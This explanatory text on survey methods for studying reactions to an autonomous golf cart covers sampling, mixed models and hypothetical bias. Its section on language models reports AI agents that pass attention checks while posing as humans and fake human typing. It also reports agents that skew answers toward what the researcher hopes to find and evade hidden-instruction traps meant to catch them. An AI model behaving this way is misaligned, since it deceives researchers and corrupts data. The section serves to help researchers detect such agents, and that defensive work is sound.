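In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a nearly complete list, such as all home addresses, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. This is the best way to measure what share of the public holds an opinion, but it is slow and expensive, and most of the people it reaches are rarely in the terminal where the cart runs.

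An open advert costs almost nothing, and anyone who sees the link can answer. Researchers usually weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population. For example, women made up about 43% of the golf-cart sample, so to match a population that is half women, each woman's answers would count 1.17 times and each man's 0.87 times. Weighting can't help with people over 74, because the sample has none. It also depends on the women who answered having similar views to those who didn't.

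Openly advertised online surveys now attract a lot of fake responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey about foot care that researchers advertised on social media and through professional groups in September 2025. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had produced most of them. Weighting can make the distortion from fake responses worse. If only two respondents claim to be 80 and one is fake, the weights will give the fake one extra influence.

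Researchers can also survey people where the machine would run. Svendsen and Fatmi (2023), in *Examining Perceptions of Autonomous Transit from the Perspective of Multi-Use Path Users*, asked people on a trail in Kelowna, Canada, about running driverless transit vehicles along it. The trail connects the city centre with a university and an airport, and doesn't allow heavy vehicles. Over 13 days in September 2022, they collected 718 usable responses. Of the respondents, 83% wanted the vehicles to have their own lane, but 72% opposed taking space from cyclists and pedestrians to create it. Few members of an online panel would have known how wide the trail is when answering the same questions.

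People who couldn't stop got a form directing them to an online version, and they were less supportive of the idea. Of the 535 people who answered on the trail, 56.3% supported it. Of the 183 who answered later, 51.6% opposed it, and the overall totals imply that only about 40% supported it. People may have been more polite with a researcher present, or opponents may have been more likely to complete the survey at home. Those in a hurry may also include more commuters, who have their own reasons to dislike vehicles on the trail. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly choosing who answers on the spot and who gets the form.

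Stopping people on the trail also over-represents frequent users. On any given day, someone who uses the trail daily is seven times as likely to be there as someone who comes once a week. Researchers should give frequent users less weight when describing everyone who uses the trail, but not when describing a typical encounter with the vehicle, since frequent users will have more of those encounters. Some groups remain rare even on site; only eight respondents said they commonly used a mobility aid on the trail.

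Approaching people in a terminal seems the best way to find out how many object to one of the golf cart's behaviours. A paid panel is good enough for many comparisons between behaviours, because each participant rates all of them. An unrepresentative sample distorts such a comparison only if the people missing from it would rank the behaviours differently. Most people, young or old, probably want a cart to stop for a child, but someone who walks slowly may feel very differently from others about being followed by one.

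### Language models that take surveys

Researchers who use attention checks assume that anyone who passes is a person paying attention. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to test this. One part of the agent read the survey page and turned any pictures into text descriptions. The other part, a language model, chose answers to suit an invented person of a given age, income and education, and kept track of its earlier answers. The agent then clicked and typed at a human pace and made typing errors.

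The agent, running on OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini, passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. It could also read a vignette and correctly answer questions about it, so adding a sketch or a comprehension question to a cart survey would not reliably keep such an agent out.

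More worryingly, Westwood found that the agent could infer what a researcher hoped to find and produce answers that confirmed it. Agents like this could therefore create a false effect, whereas careless respondents mostly make real effects harder to detect. An agent asked to imagine being a pedestrian might well give the answers expected of a pedestrian, and the researchers would see a clear difference between the roles.

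Westwood showed what an agent can do but didn't show how many are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the debate confuses three things: people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that join a panel and take surveys on their own for months. Panels such as Prolific keep track of members' devices and past answers, which makes the third much harder. They also complain that Westwood didn't release the code. PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. The distinction is sound, though one of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

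Survey panel companies have also responded to the threat of AI agents taking surveys. Verasight explains in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) that members must have a US mobile number from a paid carrier, and that it checks their location and compares their details with public records. It also limits how many surveys each member can take, which makes running an agent less profitable. CloudResearch concedes in *AI bots and the real threat to online research data quality* that building a survey-taking agent no longer requires programming skills, but argues that organised human fraud is the older and bigger problem.

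### How many answers are fake?

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published the most useful independent figures in October. They put 12 tests into a survey and gave it to 211 people in person, so that they knew these respondents were human. They also gave it to several AI agents. Some tests were useless because the agents nearly always passed, and others because more than 16% of the humans failed. Five tests worked well:

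- **Typing.** The survey records keystrokes and flags typing that is too fast or too even, or suspicious pasting.
- **Questions that are too hard for people.** A respondent who answers them correctly is probably using AI.
- **Hidden instructions, in two versions.** Transparent text, which people can't see, tells the reader to choose or write something unlikely.
- **reCAPTCHA.** Google's software scores how human the respondent's behaviour on the page looks.

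Zhang and colleagues then ran the survey on seven online platforms and counted everyone who failed at least one of the five:

| Respondents | Share who failed |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |
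| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |

The difference between Prolific respondents and the people tested in person isn't statistically significant. Some failures on every platform must also come from real people who looked up an answer or pasted text, which is hard to do in front of a research assistant.

A study funded by Prolific, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found lower figures. It surveyed 5,200 people on ten platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere. The main detector looks for signs of automation in the respondent's browser, so it wouldn't flag a person who pastes from a chatbot, which may explain much of the gap. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed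 by AI and 124 completed by humans. But the AI surveys came from only five kinds of agent, and Westwood pointed out that outsiders can't check the tool because Prolific hasn't released it.

The flagged responses were also poor, while real AI agents outperformed humans on nearly every quality measure, so the researchers concluded that they had mostly caught old-fashioned scripted bots. How reassuring this is depends on whether the detector also catches good agents in real surveys.

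Both studies found that Mechanical Turk performed far worse than the other platforms. This is weak evidence about the golf-cart answers from 2021, when people couldn't yet get a chatbot to fill in a survey for them, though older kinds of fraud already existed.

The Prolific-funded study also found that the type of platform affected the quality of human answers several times more than AI did. Panels that manage their own members did best, and marketplaces that pass respondents along from other suppliers did worst. Bradley (2026), in *The AI agent debate in online research*, puts the cost of each good respondent at $8.26 on self-managed panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. Bradley is the chief executive of Prolific, which sells access to the first kind, so the exact ratio deserves some caution, but discarding bad answers does raise the cost of each usable one.

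### Checking the answers

Zhang and colleagues show that removing suspicious responses can change a result. They asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests averaged 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. With everyone included, the Mechanical Turk sample seemed much more tolerant than the people tested in person. Without the suspicious responses, the difference between the two samples was no longer significant.

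The fewer AI agents a panel contains, the more likely it is that a flagged respondent is human. Suppose 10 of 1,000 respondents are AI agents, and the tests catch all ten but also flag 2.4% of the humans. About 24 of the 34 flagged respondents will be human. Researchers should therefore set exclusion rules before seeing the results and not refuse payment because of a single flag. As with role checks, they should report the results with and without the excluded respondents.

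Some tests are also unfair to people whom cart surveys already miss. A screen reader may read the transparent text aloud, so a blind participant could follow the hidden instruction and be mistaken for a machine. Someone who dictates her answers may produce very few keystrokes. Researchers who want to include these people need another way to verify them, such as a short phone call.

The tests will also become less effective over time. When Zhang and colleagues gave an expert full knowledge of the tests, the expert built an agent that was never caught. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about eight for a human, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That is unprofitable at present, but the cost may well fall. Researchers should vary their tests and avoid publishing the exact ones they plan to reuse.

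These methods mainly detect agents that complete the whole survey. Many people do the ratings themselves but ask a chatbot for the written explanations, and they are harder to catch. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% said they had used AI for open-ended questions. In a pilot reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with such a question, though copying doesn't prove that they used AI. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has a detector for AI-written answers with a precision of more than 99%, so nearly everything it flags is AI-written, but it may still miss some AI-written answers.

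In a survey like the golf-cart one, explanations copied from a chatbot could be worse than missing ones. A chatbot asked why a cart should keep left will probably give the obvious answer, that faster traffic keeps left. If a third of participants used a chatbot today, the most popular reason would look even more popular, and there would be fewer of the odd remarks that reveal a badly drawn sketch.

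### Using models instead of people

Some researchers deliberately use language models as respondents, because it is cheap and simulating a pedestrian who steps in front of a car puts nobody at risk. In early attempts, researchers simply told a model which group to imitate. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes work in which this brought the models' opinions only modestly closer to those of the real group, and suggests that age, sex and income give too little information about a person.

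In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the model much more information and compared it with people facing a real vehicle. They recruited 20 people living in Japan, 16 of them men, with an average age of 28. Two weeks before the experiment, the participants answered questions about themselves, took a personality test and wrote about their views on autonomous driving. A language model turned each person's answers into a persona, a short description of that person and how they might make decisions. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, then played the 20 personas.

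Participants stood near a road in a closed-off area while an autonomous car approached at up to 20 km/h. The car either stopped or drove past, and it had a light strip, a pair of animated eyes or no display. Each participant went through all six combinations and walked across the road when they thought it was safe.

The personas got videos of the same six situations, filmed from five spots 0.8 metres apart. Once a second for eight seconds, the model chose whether to move or wait, and the next clip showed the view from its current position. Afterwards it answered the same questions as the people.

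On average, the people started crossing after 5.07 seconds and the personas after 5.25, which is not a significant difference. The two groups also gave similar ratings for their trust in the car (3.03 and 2.97 out of 5) and their acceptance of it.

The averages hide some differences between the personas and the humans. When the car with eyes stopped, their crossing times differed significantly. With the light strip, the personas waited more when the car stopped than when it drove past, which makes little sense. The personas' crossing times also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.72 seconds compared with 1.67 for the humans. A researcher who used the personas to plan a sample size could therefore recruit less than a fifth of the people needed.

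The personas were also overconfident. They rated their confidence in their decisions at 4.53 on average, while people rated theirs at 3.50. All 20 personas rated their behaviour 5 out of 5 for how genuine it was compared with real life.

The human respondents' answers also revealed problems that the personas' answers did not. Two people thought the eyes showed where the car was about to go, not that it had seen them. Three found the light confusing, and one of them was unsure whether green was meant for the pedestrian or the car. A misunderstanding like that could get someone run over, and finding it is one of the main reasons to run such a study.

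Gui and colleagues recommend using personas to explore an unfamiliar topic and to rehearse a study before people take part, for example to find unclear instructions. They advise against using them to find overlooked problems or asking them to rate their own internal states. The second warning applies to most of the golf-cart survey, because the Godspeed scale measures feelings. Personas could reasonably check whether the nine scenarios make sense in order, but not whether being followed is unpleasant.

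Tchernichovski and Jacoby make a similar point in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (2026), noting that an AI agent can write fluently about a shampoo it has never used. Most human participants have never encountered an autonomous cart either, but they have related experience, such as having a suitcase roll over their foot in a crowd.

Gui and colleagues also interviewed five researchers who run field studies. Two would use personas to support such a study, two wouldn't and one was undecided. One suggested simulating people who are hard to recruit, such as those with disabilities, once someone has shown that the simulation is reliable for them. A cart designer who wanted to fill the gaps in the golf-cart sample this way would first have to survey a good number of real wheelchair users to show that simulated ones answer like them.

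## Analysing the answers

The golf-cart survey has a mixed factorial design. "Factorial" means that every combination of role and behaviour occurs, and "mixed" means that role is a between-subjects factor and behaviour a within-subjects one. When the cart was behind a group, for example, two roles and two behaviours gave four average ratings to compare. The 232 ratings used for these averages came from only 116 people, because each person rated both behaviours.

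Treating the 232 ratings as if each came from a different person would cause two errors. It would overstate the evidence about roles, because two ratings from one nervous person provide less information about how pedestrians differ from passengers than ratings from two people would. It would also understate the evidence about behaviours, because it would ignore the fact that each person's general nervousness cancels out when their two ratings are compared. If a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, the correct standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is about 22% larger for the roles and 29% smaller for the behaviours than this analysis would give.

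### A model for one scenario

Golchoubian and colleagues used linear mixed-effects models, which handle this by giving each person a term of their own. ("Mixed" has another meaning here: some effects are the same for everyone and others vary from person to person.) For the cart behind a group, the model could be:

rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × asks + *b*₂ × pedestrian + *b*₃ × asks × pedestrian + person + noise

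"Asks" is 1 if the cart requests a way through and 0 if it follows. "Pedestrian" is 1 for people in the pedestrian role and 0 for passengers. The coefficients then have these meanings:

- *b*₀ is the average safety rating that passengers give when the cart follows.
- *b*₁ is how much the passengers' rating changes when the cart asks instead.
- *b*₂ is how much pedestrians differ from passengers when the cart follows.
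- *b*₃, the interaction, is how much more or less asking changes the rating for pedestrians than for passengers.

The person term captures whether someone generally gives high or low marks, and the noise is whatever remains.

The paper gives standard errors and *t*-values, and multiplying the two gives the coefficient. For asking, this is 0.16 × −3.81, or about −0.61 points on the five-point scale. For the pedestrian role, it is 0.18 × −3.07, or about −0.55. The researchers looked for interactions and report none for these ratings, so *b*₃ drops out and the two differences add. If passengers rated following at 4.0 (an invented figure), they would rate asking at 3.39, and pedestrians would rate following at 3.45 and asking at 2.84.

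When the model does include an interaction, *b*₁ describes only the baseline role, but it is easy to report it as the effect on everyone. This may have happened with the cart that was about to turn. Compared with movement alone, the paper reports *t*-values of 10.84 for flashing lights and 6.4 for a projected path, apparently for all participants. It also reports 4.43 for lights over the path, but only for passengers. All three have a standard error of 0.14, so if they describe the same people, the third value should be close to the difference between the first two, which is 4.44. The match is so close that they almost certainly do. Either the first two are for passengers only, or the third is for everyone, in which case there is little reason to think that participants in different roles disagreed about lights.

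### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when no real difference exists. A study's power is its chance of getting a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. With 57 people in one role and 59 in the other, the smallest difference between roles that the golf-cart survey could detect with 80% power is about

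2.8 × √(1/57 + 1/59) ≈ 0.52 standard deviations.

The 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of estimates to be significant. The standard deviation of the safety ratings seems to have been about one point, so the survey could reliably detect role differences of about half a point or more. If the true difference were half that size, the survey would have had only about a 29% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 230 people per role.

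Comparisons between behaviours usually have more power, but not always much more. When a single walker approached the cart, passengers rated passing on the right about 0.72 points safer than waiting, with a standard error of 0.21. The comparison between passing on the right and on the left should have had a similar standard error. If passengers felt 0.4 points safer with the cart on the right, the survey had slightly less than an even chance of detecting the difference. Golchoubian and colleagues accurately report that they found no preference for either side when there was a single walker, but a designer could easily read this as "the side doesn't matter".

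To support that stronger claim, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, which should be the smallest difference that would make the designer program the cart differently. Then they test whether the true difference is smaller than the margin in both directions. In practice, they calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that all of it lies inside the margin. (It is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

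Suppose the margin is 0.3 points, and passengers rate the right 0.05 points safer than the left, with a standard error of 0.21. The interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.40, so the result is inconclusive because a difference that matters is still possible. With four times as many people, the same ratings would give an interval from −0.12 to 0.22, and the researchers could call the two sides equivalent for their purposes. They have to choose the margin before seeing the data, because with a margin of 0.5 the smaller survey would also have shown equivalence.

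### Tests for tick-all answers

The ordinary (Pearson) chi-square test checks whether counts differ by more than chance would explain. It assumes that each person adds to only one count. Koziol and Bilder (2014), in *MRCV*, explain that questions where people can tick all the answers that apply break this assumption, because one person can add to several counts.

The following example is invented. In each of two surveys, 50 people tick the sides of a corridor where they would like the cart to drive:

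| | Survey A | Survey B |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked only left | 15 | 25 |
| Ticked only right | 0 | 10 |
| Ticked both | 25 | 15 |
| Ticked neither | 10 | 0 |
| **Total ticks for left** | 40 | 40 |
| **Total ticks for right** | 25 | 25 |

An ordinary chi-square test uses only the totals, so it gives the same *p*-value of 0.06 for both surveys, which is not significant. But in Survey A everyone who ticked only one side ticked the left, which is very strong evidence of a difference between the sides. McNemar's test compares the number of people who ticked only the left with the number who ticked only the right. It gives a *p*-value below 0.0001 for Survey A and about 0.02 for Survey B.

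The ordinary chi-square test can even give contradictory results. In both surveys, 10 people did not tick "left" and 25 did not tick "right". Running the test on these blanks gives a *p*-value of 0.01, although the blanks contain the same information as the ticks. Koziol and Bilder cite earlier work that found this inconsistency.

The ordinary test was too cautious here, but it can also exaggerate. If most people who tick one of "stop" and "slow down" also tick the other, researchers who add the two sets of ticks together count those people twice.

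Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to three or more options, and free software such as *cochranQ* (Castura, 2025) can run it. *Clinical Decision-Making After Receptor Conversion Following Neoadjuvant Therapy in Breast Cancer*, a survey of doctors, used both tests because the same doctors had given all the answers.

Comparing tick-all answers between roles requires a different method, because each person can tick several options. Koziol and Bilder's software makes a two-by-two table for each option, with role (pedestrian or passenger) against answer (ticked or not ticked), and then combines the results. Because the same people appear in every table, the software can correct for the number of tables, rescale the combined statistic (the Rao-Scott adjustment), or use the bootstrap. The bootstrap repeatedly draws random samples of people from the data, keeping each person's ticks together,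 to see how much the statistic varies by chance.

Koziol and Bilder warn that the standard mixed-effects model for yes-or-no answers, which may seem a natural alternative, forces a person's answers to correlate positively. But someone who ticks "left" may well be less likely to tick "right".

When people can tick several answers, a percentage can be of people or of ticks. *Analyzing Multiple Response Questions* (Schmidt, 2026) gives an example in which 14 of 20 people tick "apple". That is 70% of the people but only 24% of the ticks, because most of them ticked several fruits. A designer who wants to know how many people would like a behaviour needs the percentage of people.

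#### How the golf-cart paper handled them

Golchoubian and colleagues used ordinary chi-square tests for their tick-all scenarios and mention no adjustment. In the scenario where the cart was stuck behind a walker, this probably did little harm. The paper prints the chi-square statistics, and Golchoubian and colleagues also describe the order of the bars in their charts. Only one set of whole numbers fits both for each role:

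| Pedestrian's choice | Ticks | Passenger's choice | Ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 36 | Cart stays behind the walker | 47 |
| Move left | 11 | The walker moves | 5 |
| Keep straight | 11 | Other people move | 2 |
| Other | 1 | Other | 3 |

That makes 59 ticks from pedestrians and 57 from passengers, or about one each, so few people can have ticked more than one option. The test results also give 59 pedestrians and 57 passengers, but the participants section has these the other way round. The researchers probably swapped the two numbers somewhere. They can't have mixed up the answers in this scenario, because each role had different options. The power calculation is the same either way.

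The one-way corridor is more of a problem because some participants ticked both left and right. As in the invented example, these answers add to both counts without favouring either side, which makes a preference harder to detect. The choice of test may partly explain why passengers showed no significant preference between left and right.

### Too many comparisons

The golf-cart paper reports 35 *p*-values, all below 0.05. It describes other comparisons as not significant without giving their *p*-values, so the researchers must have run more than 35 tests. If they ran 60, and 30 of these involved no real difference, they should expect 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false positives. The chance of at least one would be nearly four in five if the tests were independent.

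Chance is a poor explanation for most of the results, since 28 of the 35 *p*-values are below 0.001. The other seven results are more doubtful, including the pedestrians' preference for the cart to be on the left of the corridor rather than the right (*p* < 0.01). This preference is a large part of the evidence that people expect carts to follow traffic rules.

Whether that preference remains significant depends on the correction. The Bonferroni method divides the significance threshold by the number of tests or, equivalently, multiplies each *p*-value by that number. Koziol and Bilder give an example with 12 comparisons, from a survey of 279 Kansas pig farmers. Farmers who stored waste in lagoons were more likely to test it for nitrogen, with an uncorrected *p*-value of about 0.03, which the Bonferroni method raises to 0.32. With 60 tests, the golf-cart survey's threshold would be 0.0008,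 and the preference for the left would no longer be significant.

Bonferroni is strict because it guards against even one false positive. *Lost or found?* (2019), a survey of how researchers find data, used it for tick-all-that-apply questions but warned that it can be too conservative when a question has many options. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and *Constraining Participation* (2024) applied it to all the tests in a survey about chatbot feedback. Researchers sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compare the *k*th with 0.05 × *k* / 60. The preference for the left would rank 33rd at worst, where the limit is 0.0275, so it would pass.

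Benjamini-Hochberg seems the better choice for an exploratory survey, whose purpose is to find things worth checking. But someone about to program a cart to keep left should want a second survey with this comparison specified in advance as its only main test. That survey would need no correction.

### One drawing per situation

None of these corrections accounts for the survey's use of only one drawing per situation. The standard error of 0.16 for asking a group to move shows roughly how much the result might change with different people, but not how much it might change with a wider corridor, a smaller group or a cart drawn closer to them.

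In 1973, Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for testing a few words on many people and drawing conclusions about words in general. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, extended the argument to experiments where one man and one woman represent their genders. If passers-by help Frank more often than Judy, the reason might be something else about Frank rather than his gender.

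Their best evidence comes from research on child witnesses, where some studies found children more credible than adults and others found the opposite. Most of these studies had used one child and one adult. In a later study, 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults gave testimony, and 294 people rated their credibility. Witnesses of the same age differed from each other far more than the age groups did, so the earlier results had mostly depended on which child and which adult the researchers picked.

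The golf-cart survey is less vulnerable when it compares asking with following, because participants judged both in the same corridor. Wells and Windschitl exempt experiments that use the same stimulus in every condition, so this comparison is sound for that corridor. The problem is worse when the researchers compare situations. They conclude that people want the cart to follow traffic rules around a group but have no preference around a single walker. However, they used very few drawings of each situation, and the two sets came with different kinds of questions.

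*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) showed that ignoring variation between stimuli can seriously bias results, and recommended mixed-effects models with terms for both people and stimuli. For the cart, each drawing would get its own term, and the effect of asking could also vary between drawings. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) covered statistical power in such studies.

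The number of drawings matters a great deal. If the effect of asking varies between drawings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points (an invented but plausible figure), one drawing estimates the effect for groups in general with a standard error of √(0.16² + 0.5²), or about 0.52. The measured difference of 0.61 is barely larger than that. Recruiting a million people would only reduce the standard error to 0.5. Using eight drawings with the original 116 people would reduce it to √(0.16² + 0.5²/8), or about 0.24, and make the difference significant again. The survey needn't get longer, since each person could see one or two of the eight.

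Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten well-chosen stimuli are often enough, so researchers need not always aim for a large, representative set. He also argues that they should look at the result for each stimulus instead of relying on the average. He reanalysed a study with 20 pairs of vignettes about revealing someone's secret. On average, people found it more acceptable to reveal intentional misdeeds than unintentional ones, but nearly half the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Participants may have found it more acceptable to reveal the intentional injury because they wanted to get him help. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the article behind his post, also proposes a systematic way to choose stimuli, so that researchers don't simply use the first examples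 that occur to them.

A cart designer will probably find the results for each drawing more useful than the average. If people dislike being asked to move in seven corridors but not in the eighth, the only one with room to step aside, the cart should check for room before asking.

### When to call a result a norm

A significant difference between averages is weak evidence of a norm. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) recall a livestock show in 1906 where the crowd's average guess at an ox's weight was exactly right, at 1,197 pounds. An average can be exactly right even if hardly anyone guessed close to it. If people rate stopping half a point safer than steering on average, everyone could rate it slightly safer, or a quarter of people could rate it two points safer while the rest see no difference.

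A reasonable standard would have four parts, with the exact numbers set before the survey:

- **Difference in means:** the behaviour does better than the alternatives, after correction for multiple tests.
- **Size of majority:** at least two thirds of people favour it, and the confidence interval for that share stays above half.
- **Strength of feeling:** the average gap is at least half a point, and few people in the minority object strongly.
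- **Agreement across roles:** the majority holds among pedestrians and passengers separately, when both answer the same question.

The golf-cart paper doesn't print majorities for the safety ratings, but the standard errors allow a rough estimate if differences between individuals follow a bell curve and the figures cover all 116 people:

| Behaviour | Estimated share who rated it safer | Average gap | Do the roles agree? |
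|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a crossing walker instead of swerving | 94% | 1.8 points | No disagreement reported |
| Stop for a child instead of steering around | 85% | 1.4 points | Yes, though passengers felt safer than pedestrians with the stop |
| Follow a group instead of asking to pass | 64% | 0.6 points | On safety, but only passengers rated asking as less appropriate |
| Keep left in a one-way corridor | Not rated | Not rated | Only pedestrians preferred left to right |

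The findings on stopping for walkers and stopping for children come close to meeting the standard, although each is based on a single drawing. The finding on following a group is borderline. Keeping left is the survey's best-known finding, but it fails the standard because the answers did not agree closely enough between roles.

The evidence is better for a rule that people pass each other on the right. The published chi-square statistic implies that 88 of the 116 participants (76%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 84%) preferred to pass another person on the right, 17 preferred the left and 11 had no preference. But the rule is for people on foot, and participants didn't clearly apply it to a cart.

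Meeting all four criteria would show only that a behaviour is widely preferred. To call it a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, researchers would also need evidence about what people believe others do and approve of.

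## How well hypothetical choices predict real ones

The calculations so far assume that participants would act as they said they would. Most people who imagined being the walker in front of the stuck golf cart said they would move out of its way, but they answered at a screen, with no real cart behind them. Hypothetical bias is the systematic difference between people's choices in imagined situations and their choices in real ones.

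Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, define hypothetical bias without assuming a direction, because the direction varies. People usually say they would pay more for a product than they really do, but in most travel studies they put a lower price on their time in a survey than when they actually travel. Slightly more than half of the studies they reviewed found clear bias, and the rest found little or had mixed results. Most of the reviewed studies compared a survey with another experiment that was only somewhat more realistic. Only seven used people who didn't know their choices were being recorded.

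A survey can also mislead because it reached the wrong people, and the remedies for hypothetical bias don't fix that.

### Why people might answer differently

One suspected cause is that participants don't bear the consequences of a hypothetical answer. A participant in the passenger role who ticks "follow the walker" won't miss a flight. She may also doubt that anyone will act on her answer, and so have little reason to think hard about it. If she believes her answer matters, she may try to influence the result. The review gives the example of drivers who reject every toll route in a survey because they oppose a new toll road. Someone who wants carts kept out of terminals could similarly rate every behaviour as frightening.

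Comparing several options also takes effort, and most surveys pay participants the same however carefully they answer. Some participants therefore take shortcuts, such as agreeing with everything or always choosing "none of these".

It is hard to evoke the emotions of a real choice in a survey. People who are calm have difficulty predicting what they would do when frightened or in a hurry, which psychologists call the "hot-cold empathy gap". Haghani and colleagues think this gap matters most for things people have never tried, such as self-driving vehicles.

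People may also want to look considerate, to the researcher or to themselves. This could be another reason so many people who imagined being passengers were happy to wait behind a walker.

Even sincere people can misjudge their own future behaviour. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, compared people's survey answers with what the same people later did. In 2022, members of a Hungarian survey panel rated how likely they would be to give researchers their social media data under various conditions. Their ratings averaged 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Nine months later, the researchers invited them to a real project that closely resembled the imagined ones. Of the 769 people in the analysis, 62% consented, but only 21% donated their data. Taking part meant requesting files from Google and Facebook, downloading them, uploading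 them to another site and filling in a long questionnaire.

The correlation between stated willingness and actual donation was 0.28, so willingness accounted for about 8% of the variation in who donated. Willingness was more closely linked to people's attitudes, and donation to their demographic characteristics. The high rate of consent suggests that many people meant what they said but gave up once they saw how much work was involved. Similarly, a participant who says she would happily wait behind a slow group may mean it and still not do it.

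### Choosing exits on paper and in a crowd

The closest test of sketches like those in the golf-cart survey comes from research on evacuations. Haghani, Sarvi and colleagues (2016), in *How Simple Hypothetical-Choice Experiments Can Be Utilized to Learn Humans’ Navigational Escape*, compared choices on plan drawings with choices in staged evacuations. (Milad Haghani led both this study and the review.)

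Interviewers stopped 169 people as they left a building in Melbourne and showed each 14 plans of the floor they had just walked through. Each plan marked the participant's position, four exits, the people crowding around each exit and the people heading for it. If an obstacle would have hidden an exit from view, the plan blurred that exit and left out the crowd around it. Participants chose the exit they would use in an emergency, which produced 2,338 choices.

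Almost a year later, 150 other people ran through a simplified model of the same floor in 20 trials. The researchers told them to compete to get out as quickly as possible, as if they were running from a threat, and kept urging them on. They varied the number of runners and the number, position and width of the exits.

The hard part was working out when each runner had chosen an exit. A camera eight metres above the floor tracked the runners by their coloured hats. Eleven coders then spent nearly 500 hours studying the runners' paths and head movements to find that moment. They recorded how far away each exit was at the time, how crowded it was and whether the runner could see it. This produced 3,015 choices, including several from runners who changed their minds.

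#### The logit model

The researchers fitted a logit model to each set of choices. The model gives every exit a score, or utility:

*V* = *b*₁ × distance + *b*₂ × people waiting + *b*₃ × people heading there + *b*₄ × visible

"Visible" is 1 if the person can see the exit and 0 otherwise, and *b*₃ can differ between visible and hidden exits. The probability of choosing a particular exit is then

*P* = *e*^*V* for that exit ÷ the sum of *e*^*V* over all the exits.

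People are more likely to choose an exit with a higher score, but never certain to, because the model adds random noise to represent the reasons each person has that the researcher can't observe.

The two sets of choices agreed on the sign of every coefficient. People preferred exits that were near, uncrowded and visible. They also avoided a visible exit if others were heading for it, presumably because they expected a queue, but were more likely to choose a hidden exit if others were heading there. The interviews alone would have revealed this fairly subtle pattern.

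#### How many metres is one person worth?

The sizes of the coefficients are harder to compare. A logit model measures every effect relative to the noise, or randomness, in people's choices. If people choose more randomly in a real crowd, all of their coefficients shrink, even if they care about the same things. If the noise in one setting divides every coefficient by *s*, the researcher sees *b*₁/*s* and *b*₂/*s* and can't separate *b* from *s*. But *s* cancels out when one is divided by the other, so the ratio *b*₂/*b*₁ can be compared between settings.

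On paper, the coefficient was −0.409 for each person waiting and −0.208 for each metre of distance. One more person at an exit therefore put people off as much as 0.409/0.208 = 1.97 extra metres. In the staged evacuations, the coefficients were −0.138 and −0.256, so one more person counted like only 0.54 metres. The other coefficients convert in the same way:

| Change to an exit | Equivalent on paper | Equivalent in the trials |
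|---|---|---|
| One more person waiting there | 1.97 m farther away | 0.54 m farther away |
| One more person heading for it, exit visible | 0.45 m farther away | 0.09 m farther away |
| One more person heading for it, exit hidden | 0.26 m closer | 0.36 m closer |
| Exit visible instead of hidden | 6.0 m closer | 2.8 m closer |

The gap in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance. The published *t*-values imply standard errors of very roughly 0.13 metres on paper and 0.06 metres in the trials. These are probably too small, because the same runners chose repeatedly, but the gap would still be significant if the true errors were three times as large.

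Haghani and colleagues suggest that people cared less about distance on paper because they didn't have to cover it. The drawings may also have made crowds more noticeable. A person looking from above can easily see that one exit has nine people and another has four, while a runner mostly sees the backs of the people in front. Both explanations would apply to the golf-cart sketches. Passengers asked how long a detour the cart should take to avoid a crowd might well accept a longer one on a drawing than on the cart.

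Fitting a single model to both sets of data makes it possible to compare how randomly people chose. In that model, the coefficients for the drawings were about twice as large overall (*e*^0.696 ≈ 2), so people chose more randomly in the trials, which makes sense because they had less time and a worse view. The drawings also exaggerated how much people differ. Participants varied significantly in how much weight they gave to distance and visibility when they judged the drawings, but not in the trials.

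#### What "within 10%" means

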